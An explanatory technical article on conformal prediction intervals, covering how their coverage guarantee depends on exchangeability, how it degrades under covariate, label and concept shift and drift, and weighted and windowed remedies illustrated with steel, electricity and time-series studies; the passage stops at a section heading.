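# When exchangeability fails in real data: distribution shift and prediction intervals for deployed models

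## What an interval promises and what exchangeability requires

A prediction interval is a range of values with a stated probability of containing an outcome not yet observed. Grid operators, hospitals and epidemiologists use these intervals because a single predicted number doesn't show how far off it may be. The methods for producing them differ, but nearly all use a model's errors on past cases as a guide to its error on the next one. Conformal prediction, a family of methods that Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators began to develop in the late 1990s, supports this approach with a theorem that the intervals contain the outcome at least as often as the user asked, however poor the model. The theorem's one condition on the data is exchangeability, which loosely means that the new case must be statistically interchangeable with the old ones. Data for a model in daily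 use often don't meet this condition.

### From a prediction to an interval

In *SteelAgent*, Volkov, Sultimov and colleagues (2026) describe a system that predicts a steel's tensile strength (the greatest pull it withstands before breaking) from its composition and heat treatment. For one example steel, the system predicts 1,746 megapascals (MPa), with a 90% interval from 1,546 to 1,945 MPa. Any single interval either contains the measured strength or misses it, so the 90% describes how often the procedure's intervals should contain it over many steels. *Coverage* is the share of new cases whose true outcomes fall inside their intervals. Statisticians write its target as 1−α, so here α = 0.1.

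Take a simplified version of such a model, and suppose an engineer has kept 99 steels of known strength out of its training. These form the calibration set. Each of them gets a *score*, a number for how badly a candidate answer fits the model's prediction. The simplest score is the absolute error |y − ŷ|, where y is the strength and ŷ the prediction. Split conformal prediction, which Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2002, then goes as follows:

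1. Fit the model on the training data and change nothing in it afterwards.
2. Compute the score of each of the 99 calibration steels.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold q. With n calibration cases the rank is (1−α)(n+1), rounded up; here 0.9 × 100 = 90.
4. For a new steel, accept every strength whose score is at most q. With absolute errors this is the interval from ŷ − q to ŷ + q.

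If the 90th smallest error is 200 MPa, the interval for every new steel is its prediction plus or minus 200 MPa. The rank is calculated from n+1 because the new steel is counted along with the 99 calibration steels. With eight or fewer calibration cases, the rank is larger than n, so no score can serve as q and the method returns the whole number line.

Other scores give intervals of other shapes. Dividing the error by an estimate of the local noise widens the interval where outcomes vary more. In conformalized quantile regression, a model first estimates a lower and an upper quantile of the outcome, and the score measures how far the outcome lies outside that band. For a classifier, the score can be the negative of the probability the model assigns to a label, and the result is a prediction set containing every label with a high enough probability. The same argument for coverage applies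 to all these scores.

### Why the threshold works

In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) prove the guarantee in several ways, and the shortest proof uses only the ranks of the scores. Call the calibration scores S₁, …, S₉₉, and let S₁₀₀ be the score the new steel will have once its true strength is known. Assume that no two scores tie.

1. The interval contains the true strength exactly when S₁₀₀ is at most the 90th smallest of S₁, …, S₉₉.
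2. This happens exactly when S₁₀₀ is among the 90 smallest of all 100 scores.
3. *Because the 100 cases are exchangeable, S₁₀₀ is equally likely to take each of the 100 places in the sorted list.*
4. The probability of coverage is therefore 90/100.

Only the line in italics uses exchangeability. The rest is counting, and holds for any hundred distinct numbers. The argument does not require normal errors, a large sample or a good model. If the model is very poor, q is large and the intervals are wide, but they still have the promised coverage. Ties can only raise the coverage. Without ties, coverage lies between 1−α and 1−α + 1/(n+1), so the method does not achieve it by making the intervals needlessly wide.

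The argument guarantees *marginal* coverage, which is an average over all cases. Suppose 80% of steels are of a familiar kind and 20% are unusual alloys. A threshold that covers 98% of the familiar steels and 58% of the unusual ones has a marginal coverage of 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 58% = 90%. This satisfies the theorem, but an engineer who works only with unusual alloys gets intervals that contain the true value just 58% of the time. *Conditional* coverage is the stronger property of reaching 90% within each group, or at each value of the input. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, lists the gap between marginal and conditional coverage, along with exchangeability, as the main caveats of the approach. To reach 90% within a few groups named in advance, the user can compute a separate threshold from each group's own calibration cases, though each threshold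 then rests on fewer cases.

### The condition

Let Z₁, …, Zₘ be cases, each an input together with its outcome. They are *exchangeable* if reordering them does not change their joint distribution. That is, (Z_σ(1), …, Z_σ(m)) has the same distribution as (Z₁, …, Zₘ) for every permutation σ of the numbers 1 to m.

Cases that are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn independently from the same distribution, are always exchangeable, but exchangeable cases need not be independent. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the example of two variables that equal (0,1) or (1,0) with probability 3/8 each, and (0,0) or (1,1) with probability 1/8 each. Swapping the variables leaves these probabilities unchanged, so they are exchangeable. But when the first is 0, the second is 1 with probability 3/4, so they are not independent. Drawing without replacement from a fixed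 batch is an everyday way to get cases that are exchangeable but dependent. Exchangeable cases must all have the same distribution, but they may depend on one another as long as no pair is more closely related than any other.

Split conformal prediction requires the calibration cases and the test case to be jointly exchangeable (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022, *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*). The training data need not be exchangeable with them. The rank argument treats the fitted model as given, so the model may come from old data or from another laboratory. The condition is hard to defend because it includes the test case. An engineer can inspect the 99 calibration steels, find no trend or clusters, and still not know whether the hundredth comes from the same process. Statistical tests can provide evidence against exchangeability, but only from cases that have already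 arrived.

In the laboratory, researchers get exchangeability by pooling the data and splitting it at random, then calibrating on one part and testing on the other. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, point out that such a split makes the two parts exchangeable by construction. A test on a random split therefore checks the software and the arithmetic, but it does not check whether exchangeability holds in deployment, where next month's steels are not shuffled in with last year's.

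Volkov and colleagues measured how much this matters by building 90% intervals with the same method, conformalized quantile regression, and changing only what they withheld for the test:

| Withheld for the test | Coverage | Mean width of interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random records | 91.0% | 378 MPa |
| Whole grades of steel | 83.1% | 357 MPa |
| Whole families of steel | 76.1% | 385 MPa |
| Whole data sources | 37.6% | 412 MPa |

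The intervals were widest where they failed most, so a user who took width as a sign of caution would have been wrong. The four tests also differ in the mix of steels and somewhat in their number, so one can't isolate a single cause of the drops from these figures. For someone about to apply the model to measurements from a new laboratory, the shortfall of 52 percentage points in coverage matters more than its cause.

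A random split has to shuffle the unit that will arrive in use, which may be a group of rows rather than a single row. One dataset in Lawal and colleagues' benchmark follows turbofan engines until they fail, with many rows per engine. When the researchers drew calibration rows at random from the engines the model had trained on, 95% split conformal intervals covered 90% of the outcomes on unseen engines. When they calibrated on whole engines that the model had never seen, coverage was 96%. The calibration errors in the first design were too small because another row from a familiar engine is easier to predict than a row from a new one.

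### Other intervals need something similar

Conformal prediction has an explicit condition, but older methods also rely on future cases resembling past ones. A bootstrap interval comes from resampling past cases, which assumes that they represent the population of future ones. A Gaussian interval, the prediction plus or minus 1.645σ for a 90% target, uses an error spread σ that the model learned from past data. Quantile regression estimates the 5% and 95% points of the outcomes seen at similar inputs. An ensemble uses the disagreement among several models as its measure of uncertainty, but all of them learned from the same data and can make the same mistake.

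A Bayesian interval follows from a model in which the same parameters generate past and future data. If that model is right, the interval can hold even in a region with no data, which split conformal prediction cannot guarantee. The user has then replaced exchangeability with the assumption that the model is right, and it may be impossible to check that assumption with past data from other regions.

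In *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023) compared ten methods, including conformal, Gaussian, quantile and ensemble intervals, on tasks where a model estimates a number from an image. In one task, the training images showed between 50 and 150 cells and the test images between 1 and 200. All ten methods were well calibrated on data without a shift but became badly overconfident on many of the shifted datasets.

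Three years later, Lawal and colleagues found much the same when they ran 12 methods on seven engineering datasets with a coverage target of 95%. On random splits, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6% on every dataset. Under what the paper calls hard shift (hotter days than any in the training data, a new kind of engine fault, an air sensor's first winter), the 11 methods that always return a finite interval had average coverage between 40% and 75%. They found no consistent ranking among these 11 when they tested a measure that combines interval width with misses, though such a test has little power with only seven datasets.

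The methods failed for different reasons. Models built from decision trees predict a constant beyond the range of their training data. Two of them, trained on buildings with glazing of up to 25%, predicted an average heating load of 22.8 kWh/m² at 40% glazing, where the true average was 25.4. The tree-based intervals covered between 2% and 4% of cases. Gaussian processes, a Bayesian method whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data, did better on average because their intervals grew very wide. On a dataset of ship turbines, one setting of the method produced intervals that covered every case but were twice as wide as the full range of the outcome.

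### How exchangeability fails

Statisticians sort the failures by what changes between calibration and use. Write X for the input and Y for the outcome.

Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of the inputs X changes but the distribution of Y given X stays the same. If the proportions in the example of the two kinds of steel reverse, so that four in five are now unusual, coverage drops from 90% to 0.2 × 98% + 0.8 × 58% = 66%, even though the model errs on each kind exactly as before. Coverage was just as uneven at calibration, but the average was still 90% because only one in five was unusual. Covariate shift can also leave coverage unchanged. Volkov and colleagues imagine a predictor whose absolute error is exactly one for every input. An interval of half-width one then covers every outcome, even if the inputs move to a different region. Coverage depends on the distribution of the scores,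 so a shift that leaves that distribution unchanged does not reduce it.

In *label shift*, the frequency of the outcomes changes while the inputs seen for each outcome stay the same, as when a disease becomes more common but its symptoms do not change. In *concept shift*, the relation between input and outcome changes. Lawal and colleagues' air sensor, on a road in Italy, is an example. For each input, at most 1.6% of the later readings fell outside the earlier range, so the data looked similar to the earlier data. But cold weather and ageing had changed the relation between the readings and the carbon monoxide level, and the Gaussian-process intervals covered only 69% to 74% of the levels in each month from December to March, against a target of 95%.

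*Drift* is change in the distribution over time, gradual or sudden, and may involve any of these shifts. *Dependence* breaks exchangeability when some cases are more closely related than others, as neighbouring hours or rows from the same engine are, even if each case on its own has the same distribution. *Feedback* occurs when the model's output affects which cases come next, as when a researcher uses predictions to choose what to measure. Barber and colleagues have bounded the *coverage gap*, the coverage lost when exchangeability fails, by a measure of how far the distributions differ.

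A small calculation shows how an ordinary change produces a large gap. Let the model's errors at calibration follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With plenty of calibration cases the threshold q settles near 1.645, since 90% of such errors lie between −1.645 and 1.645. In use the spread doubles, and the errors now behave like 2Z, where Z is standard normal. Coverage becomes

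P(|2Z| ≤ 1.645) = P(|Z| ≤ 0.822) ≈ 0.59.

The predictions are as unbiased as before, so anyone who monitors only the average signed error sees nothing wrong. But the italicized line in the rank argument no longer holds, because the new score lands in the top tenth of the list about 41% of the time instead of 10%. The threshold would also have to double, to 3.29, to restore 90% coverage. If the spread instead stays at 1 and every prediction is off by one standard deviation in the same direction, coverage falls less, to about 74%.

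### Telling shift from bad luck

Coverage can fall below 90% even when nothing has shifted. The guarantee is an average over calibration sets as well as new cases, and one set of 99 steels may contain few large errors. The threshold is then too low to cover 90% of later steels.

For i.i.d. cases the size of this effect is known exactly. Let F(s) be the probability that a new score is at most s. Once the calibration set is fixed, coverage equals F(q). If the scores have a continuous distribution, F(S₁), …, F(S₉₉) are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so F(q), the 90th smallest, follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution, with mean 0.90 and standard deviation about 0.03. About 95% of calibration sets of this size give a true coverage between roughly 0.83 and 0.95. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, in general, coverage follows a Beta((1−α)(n+1), α(n+1)) distribution when (1−α)(n+1) is a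 whole number, with variance α(1−α)/(n+2). With 999 calibration cases, the standard deviation is just under 0.01.

Measuring coverage on a finite test set adds a second source of random variation. With 99 calibration cases and 100 independent test cases, measured coverage has a standard deviation of about 0.042, so a result of 84% is unremarkable and calling it drift would be premature. An unlucky calibration set is very unlikely to explain the 59% calculated above. The probability that such a set lowers true coverage by Δ or more is at most exp(−2nΔ²), which is less than one in a hundred million for n = 99 and Δ = 0.31.

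Real failures can be larger still. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tests models that predict chronic kidney disease on patients from the hospital database MIMIC. The models' conformal prediction sets covered the true outcome for only 22% to 25% of these patients, against a target of 90%. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the patients are not exchangeable with those in the validation data. Chance is a very unlikely explanation, since even with only 20 calibration patients, the same bound puts the probability of a true coverage of 25% or less below one in ten million. The coverage figure alone doesn't show which kind of shift occurred. Two of the models also gave a single answer for at least 99% of the patients, so their output looked decisive but was wrong about three times in four.

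Coverage given the calibration set follows a Beta distribution only if the cases are i.i.d.; exchangeability is not enough. If we measure a fixed batch of 100 steels in random order, the measurements are exchangeable, so the interval for the last steel has 90% coverage on average over the possible orders. But because the batch is fixed, the first 99 measurements determine which steel is left. Given those 99 as the calibration set, coverage of the last steel is either 0 or 1.

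### Why some assumption has to remain

No method can guarantee coverage under every possible future distribution and still give informative predictions. Suppose the next steel may follow any distribution, with no tie to past data. For every strength y, one possible distribution gives the next steel strength y with certainty. The past data look the same under all these distributions, and the method has only those data and the new input to work with. To guarantee 90% coverage, it must therefore include each y with probability at least 90%. A method that returns the whole number line 90% of the time and the empty set otherwise meets this requirement, and no valid method can be more informative.

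Coverage at every value of a continuous input fails for a related reason, even when all the data are i.i.d. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove it by altering a distribution so that, with a tiny probability ε, a case has one particular input x and one particular outcome y. If ε is one in a million, fewer than one in ten thousand datasets of 99 cases contain such a case, so the alteration almost never affects the method's data. Under the altered distribution, every case with input x has outcome y, so a method that guarantees 90% coverage at every input must include y in its interval at x with probability at least 90%. It must therefore include y with probability close to 90% or higher under the original distribution too. Letting ε shrink to zero raises that bound to 90%, and since x and y were arbitrary, the interval has infinite length at least 90% of the time.

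Lawal and colleagues argue that no method that relies on calibration can guarantee coverage when the new inputs lie wholly outside the calibration data, because the calibration errors carry no information about errors in the new region. The twelfth method in their benchmark gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones, and returns an infinite interval when too little of that weight is available. It returned infinite intervals for 98% of the cases on the five datasets that required extrapolation, which the researchers consider the appropriate response. On concrete older than any in its training data, it returned finite intervals for 3% of the specimens, and those intervals contained the true value for 67% of them, against a target of 95%.

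## Slow drift in Australian electricity data

When data drift slowly, the latest cases still resemble the next one, even if older cases no longer do. Barber and colleagues measured how much coverage prediction intervals lose to such drift, and how much of it a method can recover by relying on recent cases. They used ELEC2, a public dataset of electricity prices and demand in New South Wales and Victoria, with readings every half hour over two and a half years between 1996 and 1999.

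The task was to predict how much electricity passed between the two states from the price and demand in each. The researchers kept only the readings from 9 a.m. to noon, to remove daily fluctuations, and dropped an initial period in which the transfer never changed. That left 3,444 time points. At each time point after the first 100, they fitted a linear regression to all earlier readings, formed a 90% prediction interval for the transfer and checked whether it contained the actual value. As a control, they shuffled the 3,444 readings, which makes the same data exchangeable, and repeated the procedure.

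The method was full conformal prediction, which sets no calibration cases aside. For each candidate outcome, it refits the model with the new case included, using the candidate as that case's outcome. It accepts the candidate if the new case's score is not too high compared with the scores of all the cases. When the data are exchangeable, it has the same guarantee as the split method.

| Method | Coverage, real order | Width, real order | Coverage, shuffled | Width, shuffled |
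|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.2% | 0.565 | 89.9% | 0.639 |
| Weighted scores | 89.0% | 0.606 | 90.8% | 0.652 |
| Weighted scores and weighted regression | 89.3% | 0.527 | 90.8% | 0.663 |

With the readings in their real order, the ordinary intervals missed about 495 of 3,344 outcomes, compared with the 334 expected at 90% coverage. Shuffling the same readings brought coverage to almost exactly 90%, so the loss comes from their order.

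The misses were concentrated in a long stretch around the middle of the period, when the transfer was noisier than at the beginning or the end. The ordinary method weights all past readings equally when it sets the threshold. When the noise rose, most past readings still came from the quieter early period, so the threshold was too low. It rose only as noisy readings accumulated, and coverage recovered when the transfer became quieter again.

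An idealized example shows how slowly coverage recovers. Suppose the first 1,000 errors follow a standard normal distribution, and the spread of later errors is twice as large. Coverage falls from 90% to 59%, as in the earlier calculation. After 100 of the noisier readings, it is only about 63%, because they make up one-eleventh of the history. After 1,000, it is about 81%.

### Giving recent cases more weight

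The remedy that Barber and colleagues propose is to replace the ordinary quantile of the scores with a weighted one. The user gives each past case i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, and the new case has weight 1. Dividing by the total gives normalized weights:

w̃ᵢ = wᵢ / (w₁ + … + wₙ + 1)

In the split version, the threshold q is the smallest value for which the normalized weights of past cases with scores up to q add up to at least 1−α. The new case's score is unknown, so the method treats it as infinite. With all weights equal to 1, this is ordinary split conformal prediction.

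For ELEC2, the researchers set wᵢ = 0.99ⁿ⁺¹⁻ⁱ, so a case loses 1% of its weight with each step into the past. The weight halves in about 69 steps, or ten to twelve mornings of data. In the idealized example, 100 readings after the spread doubles, coverage would be about 86% with these weights and 63% without them.

The third method in the table also used the weights to fit the regression, so that the model followed the drift. Its intervals were 7% narrower than the ordinary ones and contained the true value more often. Such a model treats cases differently depending on their place in the order, which the usual theorem for full conformal prediction doesn't allow. To restore a guarantee, the method picks one case at random, with probability equal to its normalized weight, and swaps its place with the new case's before fitting. Barber and colleagues expect the swap to make little difference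 for most models, but warn that it could hurt a model that relies heavily on the latest reading.

### The bound on the coverage gap

The weights come with a guarantee that makes no assumption about the joint distribution of the data. Let Z be the sequence of n past cases followed by the new one, and let Zⁱ be the same sequence after case i and the new case change places. Write R(Z) for the list of scores that Z produces, and d_TV for the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Then

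coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σᵢ w̃ᵢ · d_TV(R(Z), R(Zⁱ)).

The sum bounds the coverage gap. A past case adds a lot to it only if the case has a large weight and swapping it with the new case would noticeably change the distribution of the scores. The proof extends the rank argument for exchangeable data:

1. Call a case *strange* if its score lies above the weighted 1−α quantile of all n+1 scores. Whatever the scores are, the strange cases have a total normalized weight of at most α.
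2. Pick a position K at random, choosing position i with probability w̃ᵢ, and swap case K with the new case. The new case now sits in position K.
3. If the interval misses the outcome, the case in position K of the swapped sequence is strange. This step needs the new case to weigh at least as much as any past case, which is why no weight may exceed 1.
4. The probability of a miss is therefore at most the sum, over all positions i, of w̃ᵢ times the probability that position i is strange in Zⁱ.
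5. Replace Zⁱ by the original sequence Z in each term. By the definition of total variation distance, this changes the probability by at most d_TV(R(Z), R(Zⁱ)).
6. What remains is the expected weight of the strange cases in Z, which is at most α.

If the data are exchangeable, swapping two points doesn't change the joint distribution, so every distance is zero. Fixed weights then cause no loss of coverage, unlike the likelihood-ratio weights that other methods use to correct a known covariate shift.

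The bound can be small even when the data as a whole are far from exchangeable. Barber and colleagues give the example of a yes-or-no outcome whose probability alternates between 0.5 + ε and 0.5 − ε. The alternation can be detected in a long enough sequence, so the sequence is far from every exchangeable one. But swapping two cases is hard to notice, and ordinary conformal prediction loses at most 4ε of coverage.

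### Gradual drift and sudden change

If the cases are independent, each distance in the bound is at most 2d − d², where d is the total variation distance between the distributions of past case i and the new case. This limit is never more than 2d and can be used in calculations for weights that decay by a factor of ρ per step.

Suppose first that the distribution drifts gradually, so that a case from j steps ago differs from the new one by at most εj. The gap is then at most 2ε times the weighted average age of the cases. With a long history, that average is ρ/(1−ρ), so the gap is less than 2ε/(1−ρ), or 200ε for ρ = 0.99. If ε is 0.0001, the weighted method loses at most 2 percentage points of coverage. With equal weights over a history as long as ELEC2's, the average case is more than 1,700 steps old, so the bound rises to 34 points.

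If the distribution changed abruptly k steps ago and has been stable since, only cases from before the change add to the bound, and their total weight is at most ρᵏ. With ρ = 0.99, the possible loss of coverage is 37 points after 100 steps and falls below 5 points after 299. For the first ten steps ρᵏ exceeds 0.9, so the bound guarantees nothing at a 90% target. Equal weights do far worse here too. If the change comes after 1,000 cases, about 19,000 more must arrive before the old ones make up less than 5% of the history.

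The other common choice of fixed weights is a sliding window, which gives weight 1 to the latest m cases and 0 to the rest (*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting*, 2025). Under gradual drift, a window of 200 cases has almost the same bound as ρ = 0.99. After a sudden change, its bound is worse at 100 steps, about 50 points, but falls to zero at 200 steps.

Barber and colleagues simulated both kinds of change, with 2,000 time points, four inputs and 200 repetitions. The regression coefficients jumped after points 500 and 1,500 in one simulation, moved steadily from their first values to their last in another, and stayed constant in a third. The noise always had standard deviation 1, so a perfect model would need intervals of width 3.29.

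| Method | No change: coverage, width | Two jumps: coverage, width | Steady drift: coverage, width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.0%, 3.31 | 83.5%, 5.99 | 83.8%, 3.73 |
| Weighted scores | 90.7%, 3.39 | 88.4%, 6.83 | 88.8%, 4.29 |
| Weighted scores and weighted regression | 90.7%, 3.42 | 90.6%, 4.13 | 90.7%, 3.45 |

With jumps, coverage averaged 83.5% but fell steeply just after each one, while under steady drift it declined gradually. Weighting the scores recovered most of the lost coverage by making the intervals wider. Weighting the regression as well brought the width under steady drift close to the ideal, because the model no longer averaged over outdated relationships. After each jump, this method's coverage was too high for a while because the model had already learned the new relationship, but large errors from before the jump still counted towards the threshold.

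### The price in effective sample size

Faster decay makes both bounds smaller, but it also reduces the amount of data the interval effectively uses. If every past weight were zero, both bounds would be zero and the interval would be the whole number line. The usual measure of how much data remains is the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted cases that would be as informative as the weighted ones. It equals the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Counting the new case with weight 1, this comes to (1+ρ)/(1−ρ) for a long history.

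| Decay ρ | Greatest loss when the data drift by ε per step | Steps until a sudden change costs less than 5 points | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40ε | 59 | 39 |
| 0.99 | 200ε | 299 | 199 |
| 0.999 | 2,000ε | 2,995 | 1,999 |

With ρ = 0.99, the threshold is about as noisy as one from 199 equally weighted cases, however many years of data the user has. Even with no shift, this noise makes the true coverage vary around its average with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. The new case gets a share 1−ρ of the total weight, and the split method counts its score as infinite, so at a 90% target any ρ below 0.9 makes every interval infinite.

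On the shuffled ELEC2 data, where weighting could not help, the weighted intervals were 2% to 4% wider than the ordinary ones and their widths varied more. That increase is modest given that weighting recovered about four percentage points of coverage when the data were in their real order. The intervals would widen more for a user with only a few hundred cases and a faster decay.

### What the bound leaves open

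Nobody can compute the bound for a real series, because it depends on distances between distributions and a series supplies only one observation from the distribution at each moment. Tu (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data*, proves a related impossibility for panels, in which a method calibrates on the outcomes of similar units, such as other companies' shares. Nobody can determine from the data how far the target unit differs from its peers, so the method needs some assumption about their similarity. Barber and colleagues argue that rough knowledge is enough in practice, since someone who expects gradual drift can choose geometrically decaying weights without knowing the rate of drift. The user still has no figure for the resulting coverage.

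The bound can also be much larger than the true loss. When the spread of normal errors doubles, the total variation distance between old and new scores is about 0.32, so the formula for independent cases gives a bound of 54 points, while the real loss is 31. A hundred steps later, with ρ = 0.99, the bound is about 20 points and the real loss is about 4. Measuring the distance between whole cases instead of their scores makes the bound even looser, because inputs that follow a strong time pattern can make a swap obvious in the raw data even when the regression errors look the same before and after it.

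The bound also doesn't distinguish undercoverage from overcoverage. If the spread of the errors halves instead of doubling, the distance is still 0.32 and the bound still 54 points, but coverage rises to 99.9%. Barber and colleagues prove a matching upper limit on coverage, equal to the target plus the same sum plus the new case's share of the weight. A user needs outside information, such as whether the market is becoming more volatile, to know whether coverage will be too low or too high.

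Because the loss is subtracted from the target, it matters more when the target is high. A loss of 2 points raises a 10% miss rate by a fifth but triples a 1% miss rate. A second theorem in the paper gives a tighter bound in one special case. If each past case is independent and comes from the new case's distribution except for a 5% chance of contamination, a 10% miss rate can rise to at most 10.5%, whereas the main bound would allow nearly 20%.

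Finally, the simple form of the bound requires the user to fix the weights before seeing the data, so it no longer applies if they try several decay rates on the same series and keep the best. Another version allows data-dependent weights, but its distances are conditional on the weights, which makes them even harder to judge.

### Choosing weights and windows since then

Barber and colleagues left the best choice of weights open. Their bound alone can't settle it, because minimising the bound always means discarding more data. A useful criterion must also account for the noise from having few effective cases. *Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift* (2026) gives a bound for the related problem of choosing among models, with one term for drift and another that grows as the weights concentrate on fewer data points.

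*Rolling-Origin Conformal Prediction under Local Stationarity and Weak Dependence* (2026) works out the balance for prediction intervals that use a sliding window. Under steady drift, the best window for a series of length T grows in proportion to T^(2/3), and the coverage error shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/3). No conformal method can improve on that rate for the class of series the paper considers. If a series is eight times as long, its best window is four times as long and its coverage error is half as large. For 3,444 readings, T^(2/3) is about 228, close to the effective sample size of 199 that ρ = 0.99 gives. The agreement is partly luck, because the formula also contains a constant that differs between series and is larger when drift is slow. A decay that stays fixed as data accumulate cannot follow this rule. With a fixed decay, the bound on the coverage gap in *Dynamic Regime-Aware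 Conformal Calibration for Reliable Economic Forecast Intervals* (2026) never shrinks to zero, however much calibration data the user collects.

Other methods use the data to choose how far back to look. *SPACE* (2026), a method for forecasting several series at once, starts with a short calibration window and extends it back in steps. It stops when a test detects a difference between the most recent scores and those in the window or the next block to be added.

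Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, look for drift in the coverage record instead. Their method keeps one threshold for each round of predictions, and each round is three times as long as the one before. After every outcome, it compares the number of hits with the number expected in every block of the current round that ends at that outcome. It checks many starting points because a spell of overcoverage can cancel out a spell of undercoverage in a longer count. If the count in any block is too far from the expected number, the method starts again with a short round. Otherwise, it uses the scores from the finished round to set the next threshold.

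The method's error is the absolute gap between true and target coverage, summed over all steps. This is a stricter measure than long-run average coverage, which a method can satisfy by alternating between empty sets and the whole number line. For independent data and a model trained beforehand, the total gap over T steps with N sudden changes grows like √((N+1)T), and no method that sets its threshold from past scores can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor. The method needs no knowledge of when or how fast the data change.

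However, the alarm thresholds in that theorem are so high for a series as long as ELEC2 that the alarm could not go off even if every interval missed. A practitioner would have to lower them, and the theorem doesn't cover lower thresholds.

Another approach is to weight past cases by their resemblance to the present instead of their age. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* gives the example of a heatwave, which may have more in common with one two years ago than with the weather two days ago. Lee, Xu and Xie (2024), in *Kernel-based Optimally Weighted Conformal Time-Series Prediction*, compare the latest run of errors with earlier runs and give more weight to what followed the similar ones. On ELEC2, using a random forest and testing on the last fifth of the data, their intervals covered 90% with a width of 0.22, compared with 87% and 0.30 for split conformal prediction.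 They did not compare against a fixed decay, and the most recent errors received the largest weights in the example they show, so it is unclear how much of the gain a simple decay would have achieved. Their theory also assumes that the errors have a stable distribution over time, which the noisy middle of the ELEC2 period puts in doubt.

A later test of similarity weights found no such advantage. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *Drift-Aware Spectral Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Streaming Data*, weight past errors by how closely the rhythm of the series at the time matches its current rhythm. An earlier version of their paper compared the method with adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts its level after each hit or miss, and reported intervals 28% narrower on household electricity demand and 42% narrower on hourly temperature. They have withdrawn both figures. Their method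 had used the previous hour's value as its forecast, while the competing methods used the value from 24 hours earlier. When they changed only their method's forecast to match the others, its intervals were as wide as those of adaptive conformal inference on electricity and 0.9% narrower on temperature. After tuning, the similarity weights were close to uniform, and the method did better than a fixed decay in some comparisons and worse in others.

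## Autocorrelated time series where ordinary intervals still hold

A time series can break exchangeability without drifting, because neighbouring values depend on one another. Hot days tend to follow hot days even when the climate stays the same. Yet split conformal prediction, with one fixed threshold and no weights, often covers such series almost as well as it covers independent data.

Oliveira, Orenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data*, simulated a first-order autoregression, in which each value is λ times the previous one plus new normal noise. They trained models on 1,000 values, calibrated on the next 500 and predicted one more, and repeated this 10,000 times. With a 90% target, coverage stayed above 89% for every λ up to 0.99 and fell substantially only at 0.999 and above. At λ = 0.99, the correlation between two values halves every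 69 steps. At λ = 0.999, halving takes 693 steps, which is longer than the calibration set.

### A loss of about t/n

Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, measured the loss in a simpler setting. Their outcomes were Yᵢ = f(Xᵢ) + εᵢ, where each error εᵢ is the sum of the latest t+1 independent standard normal draws (a moving average of order t). Consecutive errors share t of their t+1 terms, so with t = 10 their correlation is 10/11, or about 0.91. Errors more than t steps apart share no terms, so they are independent.

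To isolate the effect of dependence, the researchers gave the method the true function f and used the absolute error as the score. They averaged a million trials per plotted point, so the random error in measured coverage is about 0.03 percentage points. When t = 0, the errors were independent and coverage was 90%. Coverage was lower for every other t, and the shortfall was roughly proportional to t and inversely proportional to the number of calibration cases, n.

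Coverage is lost because the new case is at the end of the series. In any list of n+1 scores, at least 90% are at or below the list's 90% quantile, so coverage averaged over all positions is at least 90%. A large score in the middle tends to have large neighbours on both sides, which raise the quantile. The last score has neighbours on only one side, so they raise the quantile less. But the last score is missing at most t neighbours, out of n scores, so the difference is small.

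### Mixing and the switch coefficient

To turn this into a theorem, one needs a measure of how quickly dependence fades. Statisticians call such fading *mixing*. Let P be the part of the series up to time k, let F be the part that begins after a gap of τ further steps, and let F′ be the same later part taken from an independent copy of the series. The β-mixing coefficient is

β(τ) = max over k of d_TV((P, F), (P, F′)),

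where d_TV is again the total variation distance. If β(τ) is close to 0, the past says almost nothing about what happens more than τ steps later. For the moving average, β(τ) is exactly 0 once τ reaches t. For many common models, including stationary autoregressions, it falls exponentially.

Barber and Pananjady introduce a second measure, the *switch coefficient*, which is closer to what conformal prediction needs. It compares two ways of shortening the same list of scores by τ entries. Take ten scores, with τ = 5 and k = 3. The first version is S₁, S₂, S₈, S₉, S₁₀, and the second is S₉, S₁₀, S₁, S₂, S₃. Both consist of two neighbouring scores followed by three neighbouring scores, but in the second version the pieces have changed places in time. Writing S[a:b] for the scores from a to b, the general definition for k ≤ n−τ is

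Ψₖ(τ) = d_TV( (S[1 : n+1−τ−k], S[n+2−k : n+1]), (S[k+τ+1 : n+1], S[1 : k]) ).

For larger k, two pieces don't fit, so Ψₖ(τ) compares two unbroken runs of n+1−τ scores, one ending at the new score and the other at score k. Ψ̄(τ) is the average of Ψₖ(τ) over all k from 1 to n+1.

A series is *stationary* if every stretch of a given length has the same joint distribution, whenever it starts. For a stationary series, Ψ̄(τ) is at most 2β(τ) and can be much smaller. For example, exchangeable scores have switch coefficients of zero even if they remain dependent however far apart they are, in which case β(τ) does not fall to zero as τ grows.

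### Why moving blocks works better than swapping points

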